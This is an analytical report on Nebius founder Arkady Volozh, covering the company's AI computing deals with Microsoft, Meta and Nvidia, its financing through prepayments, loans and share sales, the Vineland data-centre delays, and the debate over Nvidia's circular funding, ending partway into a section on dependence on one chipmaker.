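# Arkady Volozh on Nebius's deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta and on competition in AI computing

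## Volozh, Nebius and the market for AI computing power

Arkady Volozh is the founder and chief executive of Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. He previously co-founded the Russian search company Yandex and ran it until 2022. Nebius is listed on Nasdaq and runs data centres in Europe, the United States and Israel. It fills them with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, is a Nebius shareholder. Microsoft and Meta are Nebius's two largest contracted customers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was USD 981 million, up 571 percent from a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reports that profits also rose sharply,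 but that data centre delays hit the company.

### Why AI companies rent GPUs

Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes GPUs for as long as people keep using it. A company that buys its own GPUs also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, a fast network between the machines, and people who can keep it all working. Few startups have the money or time for that, so most rent GPUs instead.

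A company that rents out chips also bears the risk that they will become outdated. Nebius spreads the cost of its GPUs over six years, while Nvidia releases new models every year. Nikolay Davydov, founder of the venture fund Davidovs VC, doubted that anyone would want the old ones by the end of that period (Oninvest, *The Secret of Nebius*). On Nebius's investor call of November 2025, however, Marc Boroditsky, who runs sales, said that customers were quickly taking Nvidia's older Hopper chips as leases came up for renewal, often at higher prices than before (Nebius, *NBIS Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). But those prices were set during a shortage, which Volozh described on the same call as temporary.

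The shortage explains why even companies with enormous data centres of their own rent computing power. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Taps Nebius in $19.4B AI Cloud Agreement* reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in July 2025 that the company expected "to remain capacity constrained" until at least the end of that year. Microsoft was by then already renting GPUs from CoreWeave, an American rival of Nebius. On the November call, Volozh listed the obstacles to faster growth as supply chains, permits and the amount of capital a company can put to work, and added that "the physical world cannot grow five or ten times a year". Oninvest cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that world demand for data-centre capacity will rise from 60 gigawatts to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030.

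### Who sells computing power, and in what form

A hyperscaler is one of the few very large technology companies that build data centres worldwide. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the usual examples. Volozh and the press often count Meta among them, although Meta built its data centres mainly for its own products.

A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work. Globes' *Nebius soars on multi-billion dollar contract with Microsoft* (2025) named CoreWeave and Nebius as the two leading neoclouds. Lambda and Nscale are smaller ones. Microsoft is both a customer and a competitor of Nebius, because it rents GPUs from Nebius and sells cloud computing through its own service, Azure.

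Customers can rent bare metal, which is plain hardware on which they run their own software. This suits companies that already employ the engineers to do so. They can also use Nebius's own cloud service, which it calls its core AI cloud. There, many customers share Nebius's hardware and use its software to store data, train models and put them into use. The customers that Nebius named on the November call include Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, and Shopify, which makes shopping software. One part of the service, Token Factory, spares customers from handling GPUs. Nebius runs openly available models, and the customer pays by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes.

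Volozh relies heavily on this distinction. When Nebius (2025) announced its contract with Microsoft, he described the core AI cloud as a business "serving customers from AI startups to enterprises", and long contracts with AI laboratories and large technology companies as an addition to it.

### Contracted and connected power

Data-centre companies measure their size in electrical power because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is roughly enough for 750,000 American homes, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%*. "Capacity" can refer to two quite different figures, which investors' reports often present side by side.

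Contracted power is electricity that a company has secured for future data centres. Connected power is electricity already supplied to built ones. Volozh explained the relation between them in November 2025 by going through the stages of capital spending, the money a company lays out on lasting assets:

1. Nebius secures land and a supply of electricity. This yields contracted power and takes about 1% of the total cost.
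2. It puts up the building and installs electrical equipment, cooling and batteries. This yields connected power and takes about 18% to 20%.
3. It installs the GPUs, which take the remaining 80% or so.

Based on those shares, Volozh's rule is that Nebius should secure as much land and power as it can (since these cost little), build as much as its capital allows, and buy GPUs only for demand that is contracted or clearly visible.

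The same shares show why connected power is a better guide than contracted power to what Nebius can sell soon. In August 2025 the company was talking about one gigawatt of contracted power by the end of 2026. That target rose to 2.5 gigawatts by November, more than four by June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026) and five in August 2026. The target for connected power by the end of 2026 stayed at its November 2025 level of 800 megawatts to one gigawatt. Nebius therefore raised only the target that costs the least to increase. Contracted power does show where the company could build later. Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom* reports that management expects nearly all of the five gigawatts to come into service within about three and a half years of the end of 2026.

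Even after a site's power is connected, Nebius has to wait for revenue. Andrey Korolenko, who is in charge of infrastructure at Nebius, said the first revenue comes six to twelve weeks after GPU installation starts, or sooner at an existing site. In that time his teams have to build the network and GPU clusters, load the software and bring customers on.

### From Yandex to Nebius

Nebius came out of the break-up of Yandex, which Volozh had started with a schoolmate, Ilya Segalovich. Yandex grew into Russia's largest technology company under a Dutch parent, Yandex N.V. Nasdaq suspended trading in the parent's shares on 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That June the European Union imposed sanctions on Volozh, and he resigned. He did not publicly criticise the war until August 2023, when he called the invasion "barbaric", according to *Arkady Volozh's Second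 Act* (Benson, 2025). The EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024. By then Yandex N.V. had agreed to sell its Russian businesses to a group of Russian buyers at a valuation of about $5.4 billion. Reuters called it the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion, "albeit at a hefty discount" (Marrow, *Former Yandex chief Volozh returns with AI infrastructure venture after Russia split*). The sale closed in July 2024 and brought in $2.8 billion in cash, with the rest paid in the parent's own shares, according to Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*. The Dutch parent renamed itself Nebius Group in August, and Nasdaq trading resumed on 21 October 2024. Nebius (2024) reported that it had about $2 billion in cash at that point. Its cloud business employed around 400 engineers.

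It also kept a large data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland, which became the first base of the new cloud. The Next Web (2026) lists the other assets that stayed with the Dutch company: the self-driving unit Avride, the online school TripleTen, and stakes in the data-labelling company Toloka and the database company ClickHouse.

When Nebius launched in July 2024, it aimed to become a leading European provider of AI infrastructure, which Volozh compared to the railways of the industrial revolution. By October he wanted to build one of the largest specialist AI infrastructure businesses in the world. Revenue was then running at $120 million a year, which was small for such a plan, but the deals that followed changed the company's scale.

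### The deals

- 2 December 2024: Nvidia, Accel and other investors, $700 million for new shares.
- 8 September 2025: Microsoft, $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion for computing capacity.
- 11 November 2025: Meta, about $3 billion for computing capacity.
- 11 March 2026: Nvidia, $2 billion investment in Nebius.
- 16 March 2026: Meta, up to about $27 billion for computing capacity.

These sums should not be added together, because Nvidia is investing in the company, while Microsoft and Meta are paying for a service over multiple years as Nebius delivers it. Nvidia also accounted for only a small part of the first deal. Nebius sold the shares to a group that included the venture capital firm Accel and accounts managed by Orbis Investments, and Nvidia received about 0.5% of the company, worth some $33 million, according to figures in The Next Web. Nvidia's March 2026 investment, covered in Bloomberg's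 *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026), is about sixty times as large.

The larger customer contracts have minimum and maximum values. Microsoft's runs until 2031 and reaches $19.4 billion only if Microsoft buys extra services or capacity, according to TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement*, which cites a company filing. In the second Meta contract, $12 billion is for capacity dedicated to Meta. The other $15 billion covers capacity that Nebius (2026) intends to sell to other customers first, and Meta must buy what is left. The smaller Meta contract, which Nebius (2025) announced with its quarterly results, runs for five years. The maximum values of the three contracts total about $49 billion.

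### Volozh's position and where he has stated it

Volozh presents the giant contracts as a way to finance the core AI cloud, which he called "our real future opportunity" on the November 2025 call. He describes Nvidia as an engineering partner as well as an investor, and credits a long collaboration on hardware and cloud software with giving Nebius preferential access to the newest GPUs. He also says the market has room for independent clouds because the giants "can barely serve their own needs", as he put it in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2025.

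Nearly all the evidence for these views comes from material that Nebius produced for investors. Each deal came with a press release, and most of the releases include a few sentences from Volozh, which newspapers then reprint. Globes ran his Microsoft statement almost whole. He also writes a quarterly letter to shareholders, including one with the results that Nebius (2026) published in August 2026, and appears on the accompanying webcast. He often repeats his wording. In September 2025 he said that the economics of the Microsoft deal were "attractive in their own right" and that it would speed up the growth of the cloud business, and two months later he said almost exactly the same of large deals in general. This repetition shows that his message is settled but does not independently confirm it.

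The calls do not test him very hard either. In November 2025 Neil Doshi, the company's head of investor relations, read out questions that analysts and shareholders had sent in, and Volozh's colleagues answered most of them. Nobody outside Nebius could ask a follow-up question. The company also planned to open a programme the next day to raise money by selling up to 25 million new shares. A chief executive in that position has good reason to stress demand and future growth, whether or not he is right about them.

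Some of Volozh's statements are easier to check than others. Nebius reported the Microsoft contract to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a Form 6-K, the filing that foreign companies use for important news, so the contract values don't depend on his word alone. Forecasts are harder to check, and the releases attach a notice to them under a 1995 US law. That law shields companies from many lawsuits over predictions if they label them as predictions and warn of the risks. Statements of purpose, such as what the Microsoft money is for, are even harder to verify, and the best check on them is how Nebius later uses its capital and data centres.

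Volozh has given few press interviews. He spoke to Reuters at the launch in July 2024, and later to The Innovator, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. Neither he nor Nebius responded to Oninvest for its autumn 2025 profile, or to Benson for a *Moscow Times* article that December. Benson spoke instead to nearly a dozen former associates, employees and observers, who said a lot about how Volozh ran Yandex and dealt with the Kremlin but much less about Nebius's contracts with Microsoft and Meta.

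## Do the Microsoft and Meta contracts pay for an independent cloud?

Volozh defends the giant contracts by arguing that Microsoft's and Meta's money and good credit help Nebius build a cloud for other customers. Nebius's accounts partly support this. But by late 2026, those customers were themselves paying in advance for much of that cloud, and part of the capacity meant for Microsoft was late.

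### What Microsoft and Meta agreed to buy

Microsoft's contract, worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, covers capacity in Vineland, New Jersey, where the developer DataOne builds the data centre and Nebius installs the GPUs. On Nebius's November 2025 call, finance chief Dado Alonso said the company had just delivered the first stage of that capacity, would deliver the rest during 2026 and would earn the full yearly revenue from 2027.

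Meta's first contract, for about $3 billion, could have been larger. In a letter to shareholders quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Volozh called demand for the capacity "overwhelming" and said Nebius had sold Meta all it had available.

Under the second Meta contract, Nebius will supply the $12 billion of dedicated capacity from early 2027, on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Nebius will offer the other $15 billion of capacity to cloud customers over five years, in certain other clusters, and Meta has promised to buy whatever they don't, up to the full $15 billion.

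Meta's promise to buy unsold capacity is the most direct link between the giant customers and the independent cloud. Nebius can build for startups before it knows which ones will come, because Meta carries much of the risk of idle machines. But the price Meta would pay is not public, and a buyer of last resort may well pay less than a startup would.

| Contract | Total value | Length | Average per year |
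|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, minimum | $17.4 billion | 5 years | $3.48 billion |
| Meta, first contract | about $3 billion | 5 years | $0.6 billion |
| Meta, dedicated capacity | $12 billion | 5 years | $2.4 billion |
| Meta, unsold capacity | up to $15 billion | 5 years | up to $3 billion |
| Four core cloud deals of mid-2026, together | over $4 billion | 1 to 3 years each | over $1.3 billion to over $4 billion |

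The averages assume that revenue arrives evenly and that Microsoft's five full years run from 2027 to 2031. The last row is rougher because, in Nebius' *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Volozh gave only an average size of more than $1 billion for the four deals and a usual contract length of one to three years. The buyers were two AI developers, Reflection and Cohere, along with a US AI lab and a large US trading firm. If all four contracts last three years, together they bring in about $1.3 billion a year, well under half of Microsoft's figure. If all four last one year, they bring in more than Microsoft, but only for that year.

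### Volozh's argument

Volozh made the argument most fully at a Morgan Stanley investor conference on 4 March 2026. A long excerpt appears in an investors' forum thread, Jonathan's *Nebius presents at the Morgan Stanley conference*. Volozh said hyperscalers need to grow faster than they can build, so they pay companies like Nebius to do some of the building. He said his team understood their thinking because it used to be on their side. He predicted that in several years they would catch up and build for themselves, and said, "We treat this business for us as temporary."

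In the meantime Nebius needs tens of billions of dollars for its own cloud. The contracts provide some of it, both through revenue and by letting Nebius draw on its customers' cash and credit ratings. About half of Nebius's capacity at that point served the giant customers, all as bare metal. Volozh expected the other half, the shared cloud for startups and enterprises, to become the larger part. New Project Media's *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts* quotes him warning investors not to "get distracted" by the big contracts, because "our main business model is not there".

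Meta's budget supports the first step of this argument. Peers notes in *What Meta’s Nebius Deal Signals* that Meta signed the second contract while already planning to spend $125 billion on its own expansion. Even at its maximum value, the contract averages $5.4 billion a year, about 4% of that sum. For Meta this is a small addition to its own spending, which fits Volozh's view that such customers are buying time. It also means that Nebius depends on the relationship far more than Meta does.

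After the second Meta deal, Volozh named four bottlenecks in the AI industry, the "four Cs" of capacity, capital, chips and customers, according to Briefly's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh explains why his blockbuster Meta deal isn't the endgame*. The supply of chips depends mainly on Nvidia. The giant contracts bring in customers and help with capital, but they use up capacity that startups could otherwise rent. In November 2025 Nebius had sold all its capacity, and Marc Boroditsky, its head of sales, told investors that he was learning to say no to customers.

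Volozh's answer is that money from today's contract pays for more capacity later, which startups can use. This works if Nebius can use the money to get new data centres running quickly enough, and if it then gives the new capacity to the cloud. Boroditsky was less definite about the second condition, saying Nebius would divide its capacity between types of customer according to the economics of each deal.

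By August 2026 those economics favoured the cloud. Volozh said that the four core deals brought in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, and that Nebius could have sold all its 2027 capacity on such terms. It chose to keep some back for shorter contracts at higher prices. This policy is looser than in November 2025, when he said Nebius would buy GPUs only for contracted or clearly visible demand. Nebius will earn more by holding capacity back if prices keep rising, but if they fall before the GPUs are running, it will have passed up better terms. Meta's $15 billion promise would limit the loss at the sites it covers.

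### How the contracts turn into cash

Volozh puts GPUs at about 80% of capital spending, so Nebius mostly needs to finance chips. A signed customer contract makes that much easier.

In July 2026 Nebius took out its first asset-backed loan, for $775 million. Lenders have a claim on GPUs that Nebius has already installed and on payments due under a contract with an investment-grade customer, meaning one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nebius pays 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending in the United States, and Alonso put the total rate at a mid-single-digit percentage. Lenders can offer a young company such a rate because they are relying largely on its customer to pay, which is what Volozh means by using his customers' credit ratings. The loan equals about 2% of the roughly $40 billion of commitments that Alonso said Nebius could borrow against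 in the same way.

Prepayments have brought in far more. In August Alonso expected them to exceed $9 billion over the year. On the four core deals, customers paid upfront for 50% to 60% of the related capital spending on buildings and GPUs, leaving Nebius to fund the rest. Prepayments on qualifying contracts signed in the third quarter covered more than 100% of the related spending, according to *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

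These terms suggest that the core cloud's own customers are now willing to pay for a good deal of it, whereas Volozh had presented Microsoft and Meta as the ones who would fund it. If that lasts, Nebius will need the two giant contracts less than he suggested in March.

A prepayment isn't profit, because Nebius owes the customer a service and records the money as a liability until it delivers. These liabilities grew by $7.83 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Customers who pay early also pay less later, when Nebius still has to cover electricity, staff and interest.

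Shareholders are also paying. Nebius sold 12.7 million new shares in the second quarter for about $2.8 billion, which reduced existing owners' share of the company. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in March. Both sums are well above the July loan.

In mid-2026 Nebius also introduced what it calls an asset-light model. Partners pay for the data centres and chips and run the sites, while Nebius supplies its cloud software and finds the customers. Nebius earns less per site than if it owned everything, but it ties up very little of its own money. Volozh said dozens of potential partners had been in touch, many of them with capital and capacity but no idea how to sell that capacity. He called the model "very early stage". If it grows, it will weaken the case for financing the cloud through giant contracts, because the partners will have to borrow instead of Nebius.

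### Delays at Vineland

Loans and prepayments help only if the data centres open, and the Vineland site has had problems for much of 2026. DataOne struggled to get permits for the generators it first chose, then switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells. The switch required approval of a changed site plan, and a public hearing on the plan ended without a vote. On 10 August the broker DA Davidson cut its target price for Nebius shares from $250 to $175 because of the delays (Prior, 2026, *DA Davidson Slashes Nebius Group*).

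Two days later Andrey Korolenko, Nebius's head of infrastructure, told investors that the company had delivered every stage due so far, that the building itself was finished, and that the switch to fuel cells should have "no significant impact" on the schedule. He still counted Vineland as part of the capacity for 2026.

In September regulators fined DataOne $1 million for running generators without the necessary permits. Then Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that delays at neoclouds had kept the company's spending on AI infrastructure below plan, and Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion. She named no suppliers, but analysts at the research firm Aterio, who studied satellite images, pointed to Nebius and another neocloud, IREN. They estimated that about 140 megawatts at Vineland might slip into 2027, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft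 возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). On 12 November Nebius confirmed that the later phases in New Jersey had moved to the first half of 2027, but said the customer contracts remained in force.

Korolenko's assurance had held for exactly three months. The delay also means Nebius will miss part of the timetable Alonso gave in November 2025, under which all of Microsoft's capacity was due by the end of 2026. Nebius won't necessarily lose the contract, but it will have to wait longer for revenue from a customer whose payments are supposed to help finance everything else. The core cloud is less exposed to delays like this. Korolenko said most of Nebius's contracts are for cloud services, which it can deliver from any suitable site in the same region.

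### The results of November 2026

The third-quarter results support what Volozh says about demand. Revenue was $980.8 million, 8% more than analysts expected. Nebius said customers had signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of the quarter. Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, which are software companies rather than hyperscalers, signed multi-year agreements for the first time.

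It is harder to tell how much of the revenue came from such customers. In the second quarter, Nebius reported 98% of its revenue under one heading, its AI business, which combines the Microsoft and Meta contracts with the core cloud. Outsiders therefore can't use that figure to check whether the core cloud is growing faster.

Nebius's operations covered their own costs in the quarter, but the cost of financing them pushed the company to a net loss of $37.5 million. Adjusted EBITDA, a profit figure that leaves out interest, tax and the falling value of the GPUs, was $465.8 million. After deducting its equipment's loss in value, Nebius had an operating profit of $50.4 million. Interest cost $112.5 million, and converting some debt into shares added a one-off cost of $49.5 million.

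The forecasts alarmed investors more. Nebius now expects 2026 revenue at the low end of its range of $3 billion to $3.4 billion, and Telecompaper reports revenue of $1.96 billion for the first nine months. That leaves little more than $1 billion for the fourth quarter, hardly more than in the third, when revenue grew by more than two-thirds. Nebius forecasts $12 billion to $13 billion for 2027, an average of at least $3 billion a quarter. It will have to triple its quarterly revenue soon after a quarter of almost no growth, which it can do only if the late capacity arrives.

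Nebius raised its 2026 spending estimate from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion, and intends to spend $40–45 billion in 2027. It had spent $15.4 billion by the end of September, leaving about $11.6 billion for the last three months. At that point it had $7.4 billion in cash and $14 billion of long-term debt. The shares fell by as much as 20% on the day, according to 东方财富网's *新云厂商Nebius下调营收预期 巨额资本开支引发市场担忧 股价重挫20%* (2026), which attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns.

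Volozh addressed those worries in his letter to shareholders. He expects prepayments, together with loans secured on contracts with investment-grade customers, to cover 75% to 85% of capital spending in 2027. Prepayments should bring in $17 billion to $20 billion, so the loans would have to supply at least $10 billion, and perhaps as much as $21 billion. The July loan was for $775 million, so Nebius would have to borrow at least thirteen times as much against such contracts within about a year. It would also need another $6 billion to $11 billion from other sources, such as cash, ordinary debt and new shares.

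The giant contracts therefore matter more to the 2027 plan than they did to 2026 spending. Lenders will want contracts with customers like Microsoft and Meta behind those loans, and few AI startups have an investment-grade rating. But by Volozh's breakdown, $32 billion to $36 billion of the planned spending is for GPUs, and Nebius could delay buying those it hasn't yet ordered if demand or credit dried up.

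### When Microsoft and Meta leave

Microsoft's minimum payments and Meta's two fixed commitments average about $6.5 billion a year, which is half of the revenue Nebius forecasts for 2027, or slightly more. The actual share should be lower, since some of the capacity will start late, but it would still leave Nebius heavily dependent on two customers. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, rejected this worry in 2025, telling Oninvest that a large deal was a chance to widen the customer base. The multi-year agreements of autumn 2026 are the best evidence so far that he was right.

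Volozh expects Microsoft and Meta to leave once they have built enough computing capacity of their own. If they stay until their contracts end, in 2031 and the years just after, the GPUs they use will be about five years old. Nebius's forecast for 2027 spreads the cost of its computing equipment over five years. On that basis, Nebius should have written off most of the cost of the equipment by the time the contracts end, and anything it earned from the old GPUs afterwards would be a bonus.

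Core customers can leave much sooner. Nebius calculates that contracts of one to three years now bring in revenue equal to their capital cost in 19 months, down from 22. That is before paying for electricity, staff and interest, so the real payback takes longer. A customer on a one-year contract can leave before Nebius has recovered its money, and Nebius then has to find another at whatever price the market offers. The independent cloud would free Nebius from its two giant customers but depend more on renewals.

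Nebius also cannot be sure that a giant customer will stay to the end of its contract. Microsoft says its approach to infrastructure is based on flexibility and choice, with a mix of its own data centres and rented ones. In October 2026 it cut back its agreement with Nscale because Nscale's power supply was late.

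## Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and partner

Microsoft, Meta and the startups all pay Nebius to use Nvidia's chips. Since March 2026 Nvidia has also held the right to a large block of Nebius shares. Volozh presents this as a partnership between engineers, while critics say Nvidia is helping to pay for its own sales. Nebius's own figures weaken that objection, because they show that Nvidia's money covers only a small part of what Nebius buys. A harder problem for Volozh is that his independent cloud could deliver very little without Nvidia.

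### The March 2026 deal

Nvidia paid Nebius about $2 billion for a prefunded warrant, a right to receive shares that the holder has already paid for almost in full. According to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), the warrant covers 21,065,936 Class A shares, the kind that trades on Nasdaq, with $0.0001 still to pay on each. Nvidia therefore paid about $95 a share upfront and can get all the shares for another $2,107. Nebius issues shares only when Nvidia asks for them, and the warrant lasts until Nvidia has used all of it.

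Nvidia paid close to the market price. Bloomberg reported that Nebius shares were up 15% at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, which implies a close of about $96 the day before. Nvidia also agreed not to sell the warrant or the shares for six months without Nebius's consent, a restriction that ended on 11 September 2026.

In hindsight, Nvidia bought its Nebius shares cheaply. Nebius sold new shares in the second quarter at an average of $224 each, more than twice what Nvidia had paid.

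The two companies also agreed to work together in four areas, which their joint press release lists:

- **Data centre design.** Nvidia shares design material, reviews Nebius's plans, supplies early samples and helps to get new systems running.
- **Inference.** The companies build software for running models and AI agents, using Nvidia's own tools and optimised models.
- **Deployment.** Nebius adopts several generations of Nvidia hardware early, including the Rubin platform, Vera central processors and BlueField storage systems.
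- **Fleet management.** Nebius uses Nvidia's software to monitor the health of its GPUs.

The goal is for Nebius to deploy more than five gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030. The release gives no number of chips, delivery dates or prices, and commits Nvidia only to "support" early adoption. Andrey Korolenko, Nebius's head of infrastructure, used a stronger term on the May 2026 results call, where he called the five gigawatts a "capacity commitment", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

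### What the 9.3% stake consists of

In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed that it held 22.26 million Nebius shares, or 9.3% of the company. Nebius shares rose more than 7% before the market opened, according to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026).

But Nvidia had probably not bought any more shares. Quartz (2026) notes that the total includes the shares tied to the March warrant. The remaining 1.2 million or so fit the stake of roughly 0.5% that Nvidia had held since December 2024. Investors could have worked out nearly the same total in March.

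The 9.3% figure also overstates Nvidia's power inside Nebius. At the end of March, Nebius (2026) had 220.4 million Class A shares and 33.5 million Class B shares, which carry extra votes. If Nvidia exercised its whole warrant, it would hold about 9.2% of the Class A shares but only 8.1% of all shares. (The gap between 9.2% and 9.3% suggests that Nvidia used a slightly different share count.) In March 2024, before the sale of the Russian businesses, Volozh's family trust owned 8.5% of the company and controlled 45.1% of the votes, according to Oninvest. Nvidia's share of the votes must therefore be well below 9.3%, and the warrant gives it no votes until it is exercised. Nvidia reported the stake on Schedule 13G, a short form for investors who are not trying to influence control of a company.

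Nvidia's stake has done well as an investment. The Moscow Times put the share price at roughly 35% below its June peak of $299.86, or about $195. At that price Nvidia's holding was worth around $4.3 billion, and the part bought in March had doubled in value. Nvidia thus had a reason to invest in Nebius besides selling it chips, although the shares have since fallen sharply, as they did after the November results.

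### Volozh's account of the partnership

In a *Financial Times* interview that Oninvest summarises, Volozh attributed Nebius's early access to advanced GPUs to ties with Nvidia from the years at Yandex, his previous company. Until 2022, Yandex was one of Nvidia's largest customers outside the United States and China. A source close to Volozh also told Oninvest that Yandex had laid the groundwork for the relationship with Nvidia.

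The order of events supports him. When Volozh spoke of "preferential access" in January 2025, Nvidia owned only about 0.5% of Nebius, and The Innovator reported that Nebius was already a launch partner for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's $2 billion investment came more than a year later, so it may have improved Nebius's access but can't explain how Nebius first got it.

It is harder to establish how much preference Nvidia gives Nebius. Korolenko told investors in May that the partnership gave Nebius more certainty about supplies of Rubin GPUs, Vera processors and networking equipment. He also said Nebius could offer new systems on its cloud as soon as they were publicly available. By August his teams had been testing Vera Rubin systems in their laboratories for some time, and he expected to start installing them in data centres in late 2026 or early 2027. An outsider could not tell whether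 Nebius was ahead of other clouds without knowing how many chips Nvidia had promised them, and when.

At least one rival, CoreWeave, has a similar arrangement. Nvidia invested $2 billion in it in January 2026, also in connection with a plan to deploy several gigawatts, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026). Nebius may well be ahead of smaller clouds without such a deal, but there is little reason to think Nvidia favours it over CoreWeave.

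In the March press release, Volozh said that Nebius "has been built for AI since day one" instead of being adapted from a general-purpose cloud. The Next Web read this as a dig at the hyperscalers. It is a fair description of the cloud that Nebius launched in 2024, but the company had a longer history. Volozh told The Innovator that Nebius had rebuilt everything from scratch but was "not starting from scratch". Its engineers and its Finnish data centre came from Yandex, whose main business was advertising, taxis and online shopping.

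Volozh also offers evidence that Nvidia values Nebius for its engineering. In May he said Nebius had again achieved Nvidia's Exemplar Cloud status, this time for training models on GB300 chips, and that few providers had done so across several generations of GPU. He added that Nvidia had ranked Eigen AI, which Nebius was acquiring, first for inference speed. Nvidia has the technical knowledge to make these judgements, but it also owns part of Nebius. In August Roman Chernin, a Nebius co-founder, cited a more independent source, saying the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had confirmed Nebius's leading performance in running the open model GLM 5.2.

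### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

The circular-funding objection is that Nvidia invests in a cloud company, the company spends the money on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue. Investors then take the higher revenue as a sign of strong demand, although Nvidia supplied some of the money. If Nvidia stopped investing, it would lose some of those sales.

Bloomberg described the Nebius deal as part of a pattern in which Nvidia "continues to pour money into companies that buy its chips". The Next Web reports that unnamed critics question whether such investments show real conviction or are a way of managing demand. In Oninvest's 2025 profile, Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School recalled that circular deals were among the precursors of the dot-com crash. He was speaking about the AI industry in general, before Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Nebius.

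Neither Nvidia nor Volozh addressed the objection in the March release. Nvidia said the investment reflected its confidence in Nebius's business and engineering. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI agents were "driving incredible compute demand". Volozh also argues, in effect, that the demand is real. In August he told investors that Nebius had auctioned some capacity on Blackwell chips for 15% more than it had ever charged.

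Nebius expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026, as Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reports. Volozh puts GPUs at some 80% of the cost, which would mean about $21.6 billion for GPUs and the hardware around them. Nvidia's $2 billion equals 7% of the total, and even if Nebius spent all of it on hardware, it would cover only 9% of the hardware bill.

Nvidia does not receive the whole $21.6 billion. In August, Nebius's finance chief, Dado Alonso, listed "GPU-related hardware" separately from GPUs among the main items of spending, and other manufacturers make some of that equipment. Nebius does not publish Nvidia's share. If that share were half, Nvidia would receive $10.8 billion, and its investment would equal 19% of its sales to Nebius. That would be a much larger discount on the year's purchases, but most of what Nebius paid Nvidia would still come from other sources.

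According to the filing, Nebius will use the $2 billion for its cloud and for new data centres on undeveloped land. The money could still return to Nvidia indirectly, because using it for buildings leaves Nebius more of its own cash for chips. Comparing Nvidia with the others who financed Nebius in 2026 is more useful than trying to trace the money. The table lists the main sums Nebius had announced by August.

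| Source of money in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer prepayments, expected over the year | more than $9 billion |
| Convertible notes, March | $4.3 billion |
| New shares sold on the market, second quarter | about $2.8 billion |
| Nvidia's warrant, March | about $2 billion |
| Asset-backed loan, July | $0.775 billion |

Nvidia put in about a tenth of the total, and customers will have put in more than four times as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia created most of Nebius's demand for chips.

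Nvidia's support could still have mattered more than its share of the money suggests. Nebius's market value rose from roughly $24 billion to $28 billion on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web, so the gain was about twice Nvidia's investment. In the same month, Nebius sold convertible notes, loans that lenders can exchange for shares, at interest rates of only 1.25% and 2.60%. Nvidia's backing may have helped it get those terms, but Nebius also announced its $27 billion Meta contract that month, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects.

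Nvidia may also have helped Nebius find customers. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's head of sales, said in August that "a key strategic partner" had introduced the buyer in one of Nebius's four large cloud deals. He did not name the partner. Alonso had described Nvidia in almost the same words in May, but other companies could fit the description.

Nvidia's investments can also return to it as sales through the cloud companies' customers. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round and planned to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, The Next Web reports. An AI developer can use such money to rent GPUs from a cloud company, which then buys more from Nvidia. OpenAI has rented capacity from CoreWeave, and Nvidia has invested in both. Microsoft and Meta are profitable and don't need Nvidia's money to pay their bills. The startups that use Nebius's core cloud are more exposed, because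 many of them pay with investors' money.

High prices and sold-out data centres prove less about those customers than Volozh implies. They show that AI companies want GPUs now and have the cash to rent them, but whether those companies can keep paying depends on what their own customers spend. The consultancy Bain & Company, cited by Oninvest, estimates that AI companies will need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to fund the computing power required to meet expected world demand, and that they will fall $800 billion short. If Bain is right, Nebius will have trouble even if Nvidia invests nothing more in it.

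### Dependence on one chipmaker

Volozh uses "independent" to mean that Nebius doesn't belong to one of the giants. On the August call he contrasted "independent players like us" with the three big hyperscalers, and said that Nebius supported "an open, diverse and competitive market". Chernin added that customers keep control of their data and models and can leave when they like.

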